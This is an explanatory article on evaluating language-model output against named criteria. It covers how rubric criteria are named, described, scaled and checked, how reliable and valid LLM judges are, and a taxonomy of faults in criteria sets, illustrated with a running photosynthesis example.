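# Evaluating generated text with named criteria: how criteria are written, refined, merged and split

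## Criteria, rubrics and judges

Rubric-based evaluation means judging a piece of writing against a list of named qualities, each with a short description of what counts. Teachers have long marked essays and lab reports this way. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the method to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the marker is now usually another language model. Developers use the scores to decide which of two models is better, or whether a new version has got worse. They also use the scores as rewards in training, so that a model learns to write answers that score well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reviews the literature on this practice.

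Some tasks don't need criteria, rubrics or judges. A sum has one right answer, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. But a request to explain photosynthesis to an eight-year-old has many good answers. One might compare a leaf to a kitchen, and another might follow a drop of water up from the roots. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-ended tasks as having many valid responses and no objective truth to check them against.

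### From reference texts to written criteria

For years, the usual workaround was to have a person write a reference text as an answer key and a program count how many words and short phrases the machine's text shared with it. The best-known measures of this kind are BLEU (2002), made for translations, and ROUGE (2004), made for summaries. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the main complaint against them, which is that surface matching correlates poorly with what human readers think of a text. The leaf-as-kitchen explanation would score badly against a drop-of-water reference, however good it was. BERTScore (2020) compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, which helps with paraphrase, but it still needs a reference. All three suit fairly short texts. On long open-ended work such as financial research reports, their scores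 correlate only weakly with expert judgement, according to *CalibratedRubric* (2026).

Human rating was the gold standard for evaluating generated text. Annotators scored each text on named qualities such as fluency, coherence or faithfulness to a source, often from 1 to 5. This is slow and costs money, so when language models became good at following instructions, researchers began giving them the annotators' instructions instead. Gao and colleagues give a typical example. The model receives a news article, a summary of it, and one criterion, "Consistency (1-5)", which the prompt defines as factual alignment between the summary and its source. In the article, Andros Townsend comes on as a substitute with seven minutes left, but the summary attributes this to Paul Merson, a former footballer who is in a row with Townsend. The model's output is a score of 2 and an explanation that the summary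 is factually wrong.

Most criteria in this early work were taken directly from human evaluation, as Gao and colleagues note. An annotator can ask a colleague what "coherence" covers, but a model reading a prompt generally cannot, so the written description matters more when the judge is a model. A few projects had a language model write or improve the criteria. EvalLM (2023), for example, reviews a user's criteria for vagueness, overlap and excessive breadth.

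Writing criteria has since become a large undertaking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. A judge, either a person or (more often) a language model, applies each criterion.

### Three forms of rubric, and two meanings of the word

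The word "rubric" comes from education. ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* describes a rubric as a scoring guide for students' work with three parts: evaluative criteria, definitions of quality, and a scoring strategy. Work on language models has kept the criteria but is less strict about the other two parts. Chen and colleagues sort the resulting rubrics by how finely they divide quality.

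A holistic rubric yields one overall score, as in "Rate this explanation of photosynthesis from 1 to 10." An analytic rubric yields a separate score for each quality, as in "Accuracy, 4 out of 5; clarity, 2 out of 5." An atomic rubric is a checklist of yes/no questions, such as "Does the explanation mention sunlight?", so the judge decides whether something is there rather than how much of it there is. Some rubrics mix yes/no items with graded ones, and a criterion can sort outputs into unordered categories.

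The overall score is the quickest to collect but the hardest to interpret. A 6 may belong to a lively explanation with a mistake in it or to a correct one that no child would finish. Separate scores distinguish these cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give further reasons for using them in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this kind of evaluation. If the judge scores each criterion on its own, an impression formed on one is less likely to influence the others (the halo effect). Evaluators can also identify unreliable criteria by checking how far judges agree on each one, and developers can see which qualities a system lacks. Checklists divide the evaluation further, into requirements that a judge can verify one at a time. They suit requirements such as keeping to a word limit better than qualities such as charm.

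Papers use "rubric" to mean different things, which causes confusion. Chen and colleagues mean the whole set of criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a single yes/no criterion, so when it reports that its method takes a task from an average of 7.4 rubrics to about 20, it means the number of criteria in one set. From here on, a criterion is one named quality or requirement with its description, and a rubric, or criteria set, is all the criteria for a task together with their scales and weights, even where the paper under discussion uses the words differently.

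### Reliability, validity and agreement

A score from a judge is a measurement, and the vocabulary for criticising it comes from the theory of measurement in psychology and education.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. For example, a judge that scores an explanation three times is more reliable on that explanation if it gives 4, 4 and 4 than if it gives 2, 5 and 3.

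Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named for. If a judge gives ten explanations a 4 for accuracy and gives them all a 4 again the next day, its scores are perfectly reliable. But if three of the explanations contain the false claim that plants eat soil, the scores are not a valid measure of accuracy, because those three received the same score as the others.

Testing only whether a judge's verdicts stay the same under harmless edits can hide its failure to respond to edits that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by extending an effect seen in one river basin to all basins. Human annotators confirmed which edits were which.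 With the judges set to be steady under the style edits, their verdicts stayed the same 94.5% of the time after those edits, but changed only 31.9% of the time after edits that changed the correct verdict.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 judge models that chose the better of two answers. Two of the models almost always repeated their verdicts, but those verdicts depended heavily on the order in which the answers appeared. For the more biased of the two, Qwen 3 8B, the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 19 percentage points.

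Researchers test whether a model judges as people do by comparing its scores with human scores. One common statistic, correlation, measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a person gives three explanations 1, 2 and 3 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the model scored each explanation two points higher. A high correlation therefore shows that the model ranks explanations much as people do, but not that it gives a 3 to the same ones. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first step, then measures agreement between the scores.

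Simple percentage agreement has its own flaw, since two judges who hand out mostly passes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of the same 100 explanations and agree on 86 of the 100. By chance, both would pass 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so $p_e$ is 0.82 and κ is 0.04/0.18, or about 0.22. If each judge had passed 50 of the 100 instead, $p_e$ would be 0.50, and the same 86 agreements would give a κ of 0.72.

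Published figures show the same drop from percentage agreement to κ. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply 931 yes/no criteria to reports from three research systems, the models agreed 78.5% of the time, with a κ of 0.53. One dataset in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), where a single rating dominates, has 80% agreement and a κ of 0.59. Norman and colleagues found that "85% agreement" on a popular set of chatbot comparisons corresponds to a κ of about 0.48, though some of that gap arises because the percentage excludes pairs that human raters called a tie. What counts as a good κ depends on the task and is best judged against the κ between human raters. In *Judge's Verdict*, where raters checked answers against a known correct one, the human κ was 0.80.

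Raw agreement also overstates the reliability of yes/no criteria relative to graded ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, and 38 to 58% of the time on four graded criteria, among them helpfulness and naturalness. But a graded scale has more possible wrong answers, and on those criteria the judge was within one step of the label in 85 to 93% of cases. Naturalness even has a higher kappa (0.72) than factual accuracy (0.64), though the two values are not strictly comparable because the version of kappa for graded scales gives partial credit for near misses. With only one yes/no criterion, the test can't establish which form is more reliable.

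### A running example and three demands

The following criteria set is invented, and later sections will return to it. Its author wants to compare explanations of photosynthesis for an eight-year-old, and has a judge score each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Clarity: a child of eight can follow the explanation.
- Simplicity: the explanation uses short sentences and familiar words.
- Accuracy: what the explanation says about photosynthesis is true.
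- Engaging and complete: the explanation holds a child's interest and covers sunlight, water, air, and the sugar and oxygen that the plant makes.

The rubric has at least two problems. First, Clarity and Simplicity may overlap. Short, familiar words in a jumbled order are simple but unclear, so the two criteria do differ, but a judge will probably give both the same score for most explanations. Second, "Engaging and complete" combines two qualities. A gripping story that leaves out the water and a dull but complete list could both get a 3, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which quality was lacking.

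In a good set of criteria, each criterion is clear, no quality counts twice, and nothing important is missing. Shen and colleagues similarly want criteria to be informative, comprehensive and non-redundant, where "informative" means that a criterion helps to tell better outputs from worse ones. A clear criterion can still be uninformative. For example, "The explanation is in English" is clear, but it doesn't help an evaluator compare explanations that are all in English. Asking for informative criteria doesn't seem to be enough either. Qian and colleagues had a language model write criteria for 750 pairs of answers, with and without an instruction to make them valid, discriminating and stable from judge to judge. Judges using these criteria picked the better answer in 48.1% of pairs without the instruction and 48.4% with it.

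Double counting distorts the result when someone adds up the scores. Shen and colleagues compare it to a doctor who treats two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. In the photosynthesis example, suppose explanation A scores 5 for Clarity, 5 for Simplicity, 2 for Accuracy and 3 for "Engaging and complete", and explanation B scores 3, 3, 5 and 3. A wins on average, 3.75 to 3.5. If Clarity and Simplicity are really one quality and it counts once, B wins, 3.67 to 3.33. The choice between an easy explanation with errors and a harder one without them therefore depends on how many criteria the author wrote for easiness.

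Reducing the overlap between criteria can make them less clear. For example, merging Clarity and Simplicity into "Easy to follow" ends the double counting, but the new criterion covers both the order of the ideas and the choice of words. A judge then has to decide without guidance how to score an explanation that is good on one and bad on the other.

Making a criterion clearer can leave out part of what it was meant to measure. Suppose an explanation of a leaf, written for a child, is judged on whether it is "engaging". That word is vague, so the criterion's author might replace it with two yes/no questions: does the explanation include a question for the child, and does it compare the leaf to something familiar? Any judge can answer these, but a tedious explanation can pass both, so the criteria no longer measure whether the explanation is engaging.

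Splitting "Engaging and complete" into two criteria, the obvious fix, can lead a judge to penalize the same omission twice. For example, an explanation that says only that plants make their food from sunlight loses marks for completeness because it leaves out water and air. A strict judge may also mark it down for accuracy, because sunlight supplies the energy but none of the material.

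## The parts of a criterion and what the judge does with them

Each criterion in the photosynthesis example has a name, a one-sentence description and a scale from 1 to 5 whose levels aren't described, so the judge has a lot left to decide. With "Clarity: a child of eight can follow the explanation," one judge might take off points for long words and another for ideas in the wrong order, and neither would know whether a single confusing sentence means a 4 or a 2. A fuller criterion has five parts: a name, a description, a scale, a description of each level, and a rule about the evidence the judge must cite from the text.

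### The name

People who look up evaluation results often see only the names of the criteria, so a name has to identify the quality by itself. Researchers often choose names that don't. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compare three papers from 2020 that all reported scores for "Fluency". One barely defined the word, one defined it as being grammatical, and one as following both grammar and correct logic. A sentence can be grammatical but stilted or illogical, so the three sets of scores aren't comparable.

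Evaluators also use many names for one quality. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had evaluated generated text. They found 478 uses of a criterion, under 204 names. When they grouped the uses by what the evaluators had apparently assessed, 71 distinct criteria remained. That figure is rough because the grouping involved some guesswork. Of the 478 uses, 279 came without a definition and 311 without the question that evaluators had answered. In a trial on ten other papers, the researchers agreed only slightly better than chance about which criterion a paper had used.

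Papers still use many different names for criteria. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the criteria from 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG) published between 2020 and 2025. They found 7,418 different names, which a model sorted into 117 criteria and a category for overall quality. Some of the differences are trivial, since "Correctness" and "correctness" count as two names. But the model also grouped different words under the same criterion, such as "relevance" with "adequacy", "completeness" with "comprehensiveness", and "helpfulness" with "usefulness".

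The sorting model received only the names, so this method can't detect cases like Fluency, where one name covers several qualities. The model also grouped "faithfulness" with "instruction-following", although a summary can be faithful to an article and still not follow an instruction to use three sentences. Definitions would help settle such cases, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, by Mei, Hsu and colleagues, found that papers still frequently omit such details. It reviewed 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 by hand and more than 1,800 others with a model's help.

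Belz and colleagues work out what an evaluation measures by completing the sentence "A better system...". They apply this to one experiment in which eight people booked flights by talking to a computer, and another in which 200 people searched the web. Both experiments recorded how long the task took, so in both a better system is one that lets the user finish faster. They call this criterion "Task Completion Speed". "Task completion time" would be a worse name, because a reader couldn't tell whether a high score is good. Their taxonomy defines 111 criteria this way, all taken from published evaluations.

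The sentence for Clarity might be "A better explanation is one in which a child can see how each idea leads to the next." Simplicity already covers short sentences and familiar words, so Clarity only has to measure how the ideas are ordered and connected, and "Step-by-step clarity" is a more exact name for it.

### The description

The description states what counts towards the score and what doesn't. Without one, a judge has to interpret the criterion from its name alone. For "Step-by-step clarity", the description could be: "An eight-year-old can see how each idea leads to the next, without needing an idea that the explanation hasn't introduced yet. Word difficulty and factual accuracy don't count."

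A person who reads this will probably stop taking off points for long words, but it is less clear that a language model will. The classic experiment on this is in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for judging. All three models are now old, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

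Hu and colleagues started with 1,000 well-written texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each one in 18 ways. Each kind of damage was meant to affect one quality but not unrelated ones. For example, they misspelled words to reduce grammaticality, swapped sentences to reduce coherence, and changed facts to contradict the source. The models then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. A judge that distinguished the criteria would lower its score for the damaged quality, and for any broader quality that includes it, but not for the others.

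They also wrote five descriptions of each criterion. For fluency, the shortest said only that it measures whether the text is fluent. Another gave a one-sentence definition, a third listed faults to look for, such as tense errors and duplication, and a fourth described each score from 5 down to 1. The fifth was a standard definition based on earlier papers.

GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same scores with all five versions. Hu and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on the criterion's name and on what it had learned in training about how people use that name. Detailed descriptions made it react somewhat more strongly to the right kind of damage, and they made a real difference for "non-hallucination", a name that few evaluations use. Human annotators depended much more on the descriptions. Their judgements were most consistent, and closest to what the researchers expected (a 94.4% match), when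 they had the detailed version.

This experiment can't fully distinguish a judge that ignores descriptions from one that reads them. All five descriptions of fluency were meant to describe the same quality, so even a careful reader might give similar scores with each. A smaller test is more informative because it used descriptions that conflicted with the name, for instance by mixing fluency with grammaticality. These descriptions changed the models' scores, but less than they changed people's judgements.

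The damaged texts are stronger evidence that GPT-3.5 didn't follow its instructions. Even with detailed descriptions, its scores often moved on the wrong criteria or failed to move on the right one:

| Damage to the text | Fall in the score for the targeted quality | Fall in a score that should not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | Grammaticality: 3.65 points | Coherence: 1.16 points |
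| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction: 3.68 points | Grammaticality: 2.78 points |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence: 0.15 points | Grammaticality: 0.17 points |

GPT-3.5 hardly reacted when sentences were out of order, even though Step-by-step clarity is about order. It also gave grammatical sentences lower grammar scores when they contained false statements. When Hu and colleagues left the criterion blank, the model still reacted to bad grammar and contradictions, so it seems to react to them whatever the criterion. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage relevant to the criterion but worse at ignoring damage that wasn't.

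Hu and colleagues tried several remedies. They told the models to use only the given criterion, had them list the relevant faults before scoring, had them check their own evaluations against the criterion, and showed them the definitions of the other qualities. None of these had a large and general effect. An author can easily add the sentence "the truth of the claims doesn't count here", but on this evidence shouldn't assume that it works.

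Later judges are sensitive to a prompt's wording, but not always in a useful way. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on an evaluation prompt and three variants of it, each with one change that should not affect a score: typos in five words, three extra line breaks, or synonyms for five verbs or adjectives.

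To measure whether they did, the researchers borrowed a statistical model from exam testing. It treats each output $j$ as having a true quality $\theta_j$ and gives the probability that a judge using prompt version $p$ will award at least score $k$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to award $k$ or higher, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply its scores respond to quality around that point. The true quality of an output is the same in all four versions, so any other difference must come from the prompt. Choi and colleagues then calculate how much estimated quality varies among outputs that received the same score. Their measure of consistency, $C_V$, is the standard deviation of that figure across the four versions divided by its mean. It is 0 if the figure is the same in every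 version, and they accept anything below 0.10.

No judge met this standard on every criterion, and the same judge could be very steady on one but very unsteady on another. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o had a $C_V$ of 0.05 or 0.06 for relevance, consistency and fluency, but 0.29 for coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini was steady on coherence (0.06) but very unsteady on consistency (0.92). An author therefore can't test one criterion and assume the judge will be equally steady on the rest.

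More detailed instructions usually made the scores steadier. On a set of chatbot conversations, they reduced GPT-4o's $C_V$ from 0.28 to 0.10 for naturalness and from 0.52 to 0.16 for engagingness. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, whose $C_V$ for naturalness rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Detail did little to improve marginal reliability, which is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimate. So there's little sign that a longer description helps the judge tell good outputs from bad ones.

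### The scale and its levels

The scale determines which answers the judge can give and what each is worth. If the prompt gives no guidance about an ordered scale, a model may give most outputs the same score, such as 3 out of 5. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend a limited number of levels, each tied to something observable.

When a judge sorts outputs into categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long", its overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one category. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on synthetic chatbot conversations, the judge put 81% of the answers in the right category for length. But it recognised 70% of the answers that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long, so the criterion would have worked poorly for discouraging padding.

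Choi and colleagues provide some evidence on how many levels to use. Their seven judges scored the chatbot conversations on scales of three, five and seven points. For naturalness, marginal reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three points and between 0.91 and 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent further gain, with reliability between 0.81 and 0.95. Part of the improvement from three to five may be purely statistical, since a finer scale provides more information about each output. Marginal reliability also doesn't indicate whether the judges were scoring naturalness or something else. Still, the results support the ordinary five-point scale for criteria of this kind.

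Five points are only useful if the judge knows how they differ. "Good" and "very good" don't help much, because one judge's 4 will be another judge's 5. For Step-by-step clarity, the author could define a gap as a point where the child needs an idea that the explanation hasn't given yet, and then base the levels on gaps:

- 5: There are no gaps.
- 4: There is one gap, but a child can still follow how the plant makes its food.
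- 3: There are two or more gaps, but a child can still follow how the plant makes its food.
- 2: At one gap, a child would lose track of how the plant makes its food.
- 1: This happens at two or more gaps.

These descriptions are less natural than "very clear" and "fairly clear", and they ignore some kinds of confusion, such as a misleading comparison. But they let two people who disagree about a score find out why.

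*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges follow the level descriptions or simply give high numbers to texts they consider good. It reverses the scale so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, and leaves the rest of the criterion unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should now give a 1 to a summary it previously gave a 5. The paper subtracts each reversed score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale, then checks how often it matches the original score.

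Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing has changed, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal version twice and used the difference as their measure:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

$A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of outputs that get the same score in both normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share that get the same score in the normal and reversed runs. Subtracting $A_{\text{flip}}$ from $A_{\text{floor}}$ separates the effect of reversing the scale from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. On news summaries, the open model Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had almost the same $A_{\text{flip}}$, 0.81 and 0.82. But Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4.

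Reversal lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five sets of outputs. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest judge, lost 25 points on the summaries. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five sets.

These results are partly a failure to follow the criteria, as Kim and colleagues present them, but they also show that the judges use the level descriptions. If a judge had ignored the descriptions, it would have kept giving excellent summaries a 5, the conversion would have turned that into a 1, and agreement would have fallen sharply. Instead, even GPT-4o-mini gave the equivalent score 65% of the time. This is more encouraging than the result from GPT-3.5, although the two experiments tested different things.

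Criterion writers can keep 5 as the best score. On a subset of the summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its scores 90% of the time on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed one, so the reversed scale seems slightly harder for it to use. Kim and colleagues also propose scoring each output in both directions and averaging the results. This raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but only by 0.003 to 0.040, and it doubles the cost.

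Some authors add examples of outputs with the correct scores to the level descriptions. Evidence that this helps is mixed. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples of students' chemistry answers, its accuracy on 819 yes/no decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 decisions changing from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, examples lowered the average correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.37 with one example and 0.49 with five.

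### The evidence

The last part of a criterion is an instruction to cite something in the output. Without it, nobody could tell whether a score of 2 reflected a real fault, a misreading or no particular reason. Rao and Callison-Burch's software requires a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence for every verdict. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which is better than forcing a guess when the output doesn't contain the necessary information. Whoever writes the criteria decides in advance whether to leave such cases out of the total or count them as zero, partial credit or a fail.

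With this part in place, the whole criterion looks like this:

- Name: Step-by-step clarity.
- Description: A child of eight can see how each idea leads to the next, without needing an idea that the explanation hasn't given yet. The difficulty of the words and the truth of the claims don't count here.
- Scale: 1 to 5, where 5 is best, or "cannot assess" if the text isn't an explanation.
- Levels: the five descriptions above, based on gaps.
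- Evidence: Before scoring, quote the sentence where each gap occurs and name the idea that the child is missing. If there are no gaps, write "no gaps".

Suppose an explanation begins, "Chlorophyll catches the sunlight. The leaf uses that energy to turn water and air into sugar." A judge would quote the first sentence, note that the child doesn't know what chlorophyll is, and probably give a 4. This score is much easier to check than a 4 for "Clarity". But the explanation would also lose marks under Simplicity, because "chlorophyll" is an unfamiliar word. The rewritten criterion still overlaps with Simplicity, though less than before.

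The judge is told to quote before scoring because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on news summaries, the average correlation with human scores was 0.40 when the model gave only a score, 0.45 when it scored and then explained, and 0.52 when it analysed the summary first. The 0.52 came from taking several samples with some randomness in the model's output. With the randomness switched off, analysing first gave only 0.43.

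Reasoning before scoring doesn't help every judge. When Choi and colleagues added it to their detailed instructions, GPT-4o's scores for naturalness became almost completely steady, with a $C_V$ of 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini became less steady on all five criteria. None of these experiments separates the effect of quoting evidence from that of reasoning in general. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation may be made up afterwards to justify the score, so a plausible quotation doesn't prove that the judge based its score on it.

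A more basic worry is that a judge's verdict may depend too little on the output. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, apply the yes/no criteria from HealthBench to medical answers by four other models. They then trained a separate program to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the answers or the patients' questions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50.

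Even a perfect judge would give partly predictable verdicts, because some requirements are harder to meet than others. Most answers will fail a criterion that demands a particular drug at a particular dose, and most will pass one that asks for general advice to see a doctor.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised this and ran two further tests. For each of 493 criteria, they had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of the pairs. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and failed the first and passed the second in 17.8%. This was only somewhat better than random verdicts, which would have been right on 25% of the pairs. The researchers inspected the answers by hand, but a small model had written them and some may not have been as different as intended.

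In the other test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. These figures are harder to interpret because a good judge wouldn't always change its verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". Most of the unchanged verdicts were fails on both versions. The test that changed the answer is more convincing, and it gives a good reason to check a small model before using it as a judge. They tested only this one judge, so it is unclear whether stronger judges have the same problem.

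### Drafting rules

Guides for people who write criteria tend to give similar advice. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical list, intended for the native speakers who wrote its criteria. The four rules below concern single criteria, and the last two pairs of examples are adapted from that list.

| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
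|---|---|---|
| One thing per criterion | Mentions sunlight and water. | Mentions sunlight. (Water gets its own criterion.) |
| Specific | Is suitable for children. | Uses no technical term without explaining it. |
| Self-contained | Names the capital of Canada. | States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. |
| Checkable from the text | Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. | Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier as a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. |

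The first rule rests mainly on logic. If an explanation mentions sunlight but not water, neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer to the bad version, so two judges can reasonably disagree. Abdoli and colleagues give the rule as an instruction and don't compare criteria that follow it with criteria that break it.

Being specific has the best experimental support. Detailed definitions made Hu and colleagues' human annotators more consistent, and detailed instructions made most of Choi and colleagues' judges steadier. It is much less certain that being specific helps a model recognise quality. Specific criteria also take more work, and *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes both this extra work and the low agreement that vague criteria can cause. A specific criterion can also miss part of what it was meant to measure, as the two yes/no questions that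 replaced "engaging" did.

The case for self-contained criteria is plausible but indirect. Abdoli and colleagues had five models judge answers about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture, and compared their scores with those of native speakers. All five models' scores were further from the human scores on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The models had the most trouble with criteria that depended on a native speaker's unstated knowledge. One would expect this if judges need the facts written into the criteria. But the researchers didn't test the same criterion with and without the facts, and cultural questions may be harder to judge for other reasons.

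When Kim and colleagues reversed the scales for scoring news summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected on consistency, which they could check against the original article, and most affected on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, was most affected on consistency of the three. On a second set of outputs, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the advantage of checkable criteria as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would require rewriting the criteria while keeping the tasks the same.

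## How criteria sets fail and how the faults are detected

The drafting rules above apply to one criterion at a time, so a set of criteria that follow all of them can still leave out something important, count one quality twice, or give most of the points to trivia. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) covers faults in both single criteria and whole sets. Its Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), from the company Snorkel AI, lists nine faults. Qi and colleagues published an earlier version with eight faults the same year.

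The list of faults came from four rounds in which experts reviewed 85 real rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. In the first round, the experts wrote down whatever they thought was wrong, and GPT-5.2 grouped their comments into candidate faults. In later rounds, they labelled new rubrics with the current list and revised it, until they found no new faults.

### Nine faults

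Nearly all of these examples come from Aich and colleagues, in shortened form.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The score depends on a word of judgement that the criterion doesn't tie to anything observable. | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed." |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact but has no answer, source or procedure to check it against. | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, without a list of the totals. |
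| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements, with no rule for partial credit. | The summary is clear, accurate, concise and engaging: 10 points. |
| Missing | No criterion covers something that the task requires. | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but the criteria cover only tone and grammar. |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades something the task didn't ask for, or rests on a false assumption. | A haiku about winter has to include five academic citations. |
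| Rigid | The criterion accepts only one of several good ways to meet a requirement. | A program that reads a data file has to use one particular software library. |
| Redundant | Two or more criteria score the same thing. | "Clear writing", "Clarity of prose" and "Writing is easy to understand" earn 5 points each. |
| Hackable | An answer can earn top marks through padding. | A recommendation gets full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not. |
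| Miscalibrated weights | The points don't match the importance of the requirements. | A memo on whether to freeze a project earns 5 points each for its filename, one statistic and its headings, and 1 point for the right recommendation. |

In the last example, a memo that makes the wrong recommendation can still get 15 of the 16 points.

Faults that look alike can need different repairs. The criterion "Totals are correct" is already clear, so rewording it wouldn't help, but the judge needs the correct totals to check against. "The summary is clear" needs a statement of what counts as clear. A rigid criterion is based on a real requirement and only needs loosening, while a misaligned one usually has to be removed.

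The photosynthesis rubric has at least three of the nine faults. "Engaging and complete" is non-atomic, and "engaging" is subjective. Accuracy is ungrounded, because the judge has no list of facts to check the explanation against and has to rely on what it already knows. (For photosynthesis at this level, that is probably enough.)

Clarity and Simplicity overlap, but they aren't redundant by RIFT's test, because removing either one would change what the rubric evaluates, not just the points it awards. Aich and colleagues also don't count criteria as redundant merely because they depend on each other, as "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" do. Both rules apply only to the criteria's wording, so they don't show how often a judge gives two criteria the same score.

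### Signals in the rubric itself

Aich and colleagues calculate signals from the task and the rubric to detect faults before anyone uses the rubric to judge an output. They borrowed most of these signals from educational and psychological testing.

One is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task, and $n$ of them say that it is:

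$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Suppose a panel of five rates three criteria for the photosynthesis explanation. All five call "Says that the plant needs sunlight" essential, so its ratio is (5 − 2.5)/2.5, or 1. Three call "Explains every technical term" essential, which gives 0.2, and one calls "Includes a joke" essential, which gives −0.6. The average for the set is 0.2. With a panel this small, one changed vote moves a criterion's ratio by 0.4.

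GPT-5.5 simulates the expert panel in this research. It reads the task, writes five one-line profiles, then votes in each role. For a review of how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, the profiles were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. All five votes come from the same model, so they probably share its mistakes, and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it would be from five people.

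The redundancy score measures how similar the criteria are to each other by averaging the similarity of every pair that reaches at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same. If no pair reaches 0.8, the score is 0. A rubric with one pair at 0.90 therefore scores higher than a rubric with ten pairs at 0.85, although the second has far more duplication. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) uses the share of all pairs that exceed a threshold, which better reflects the extent of duplication.

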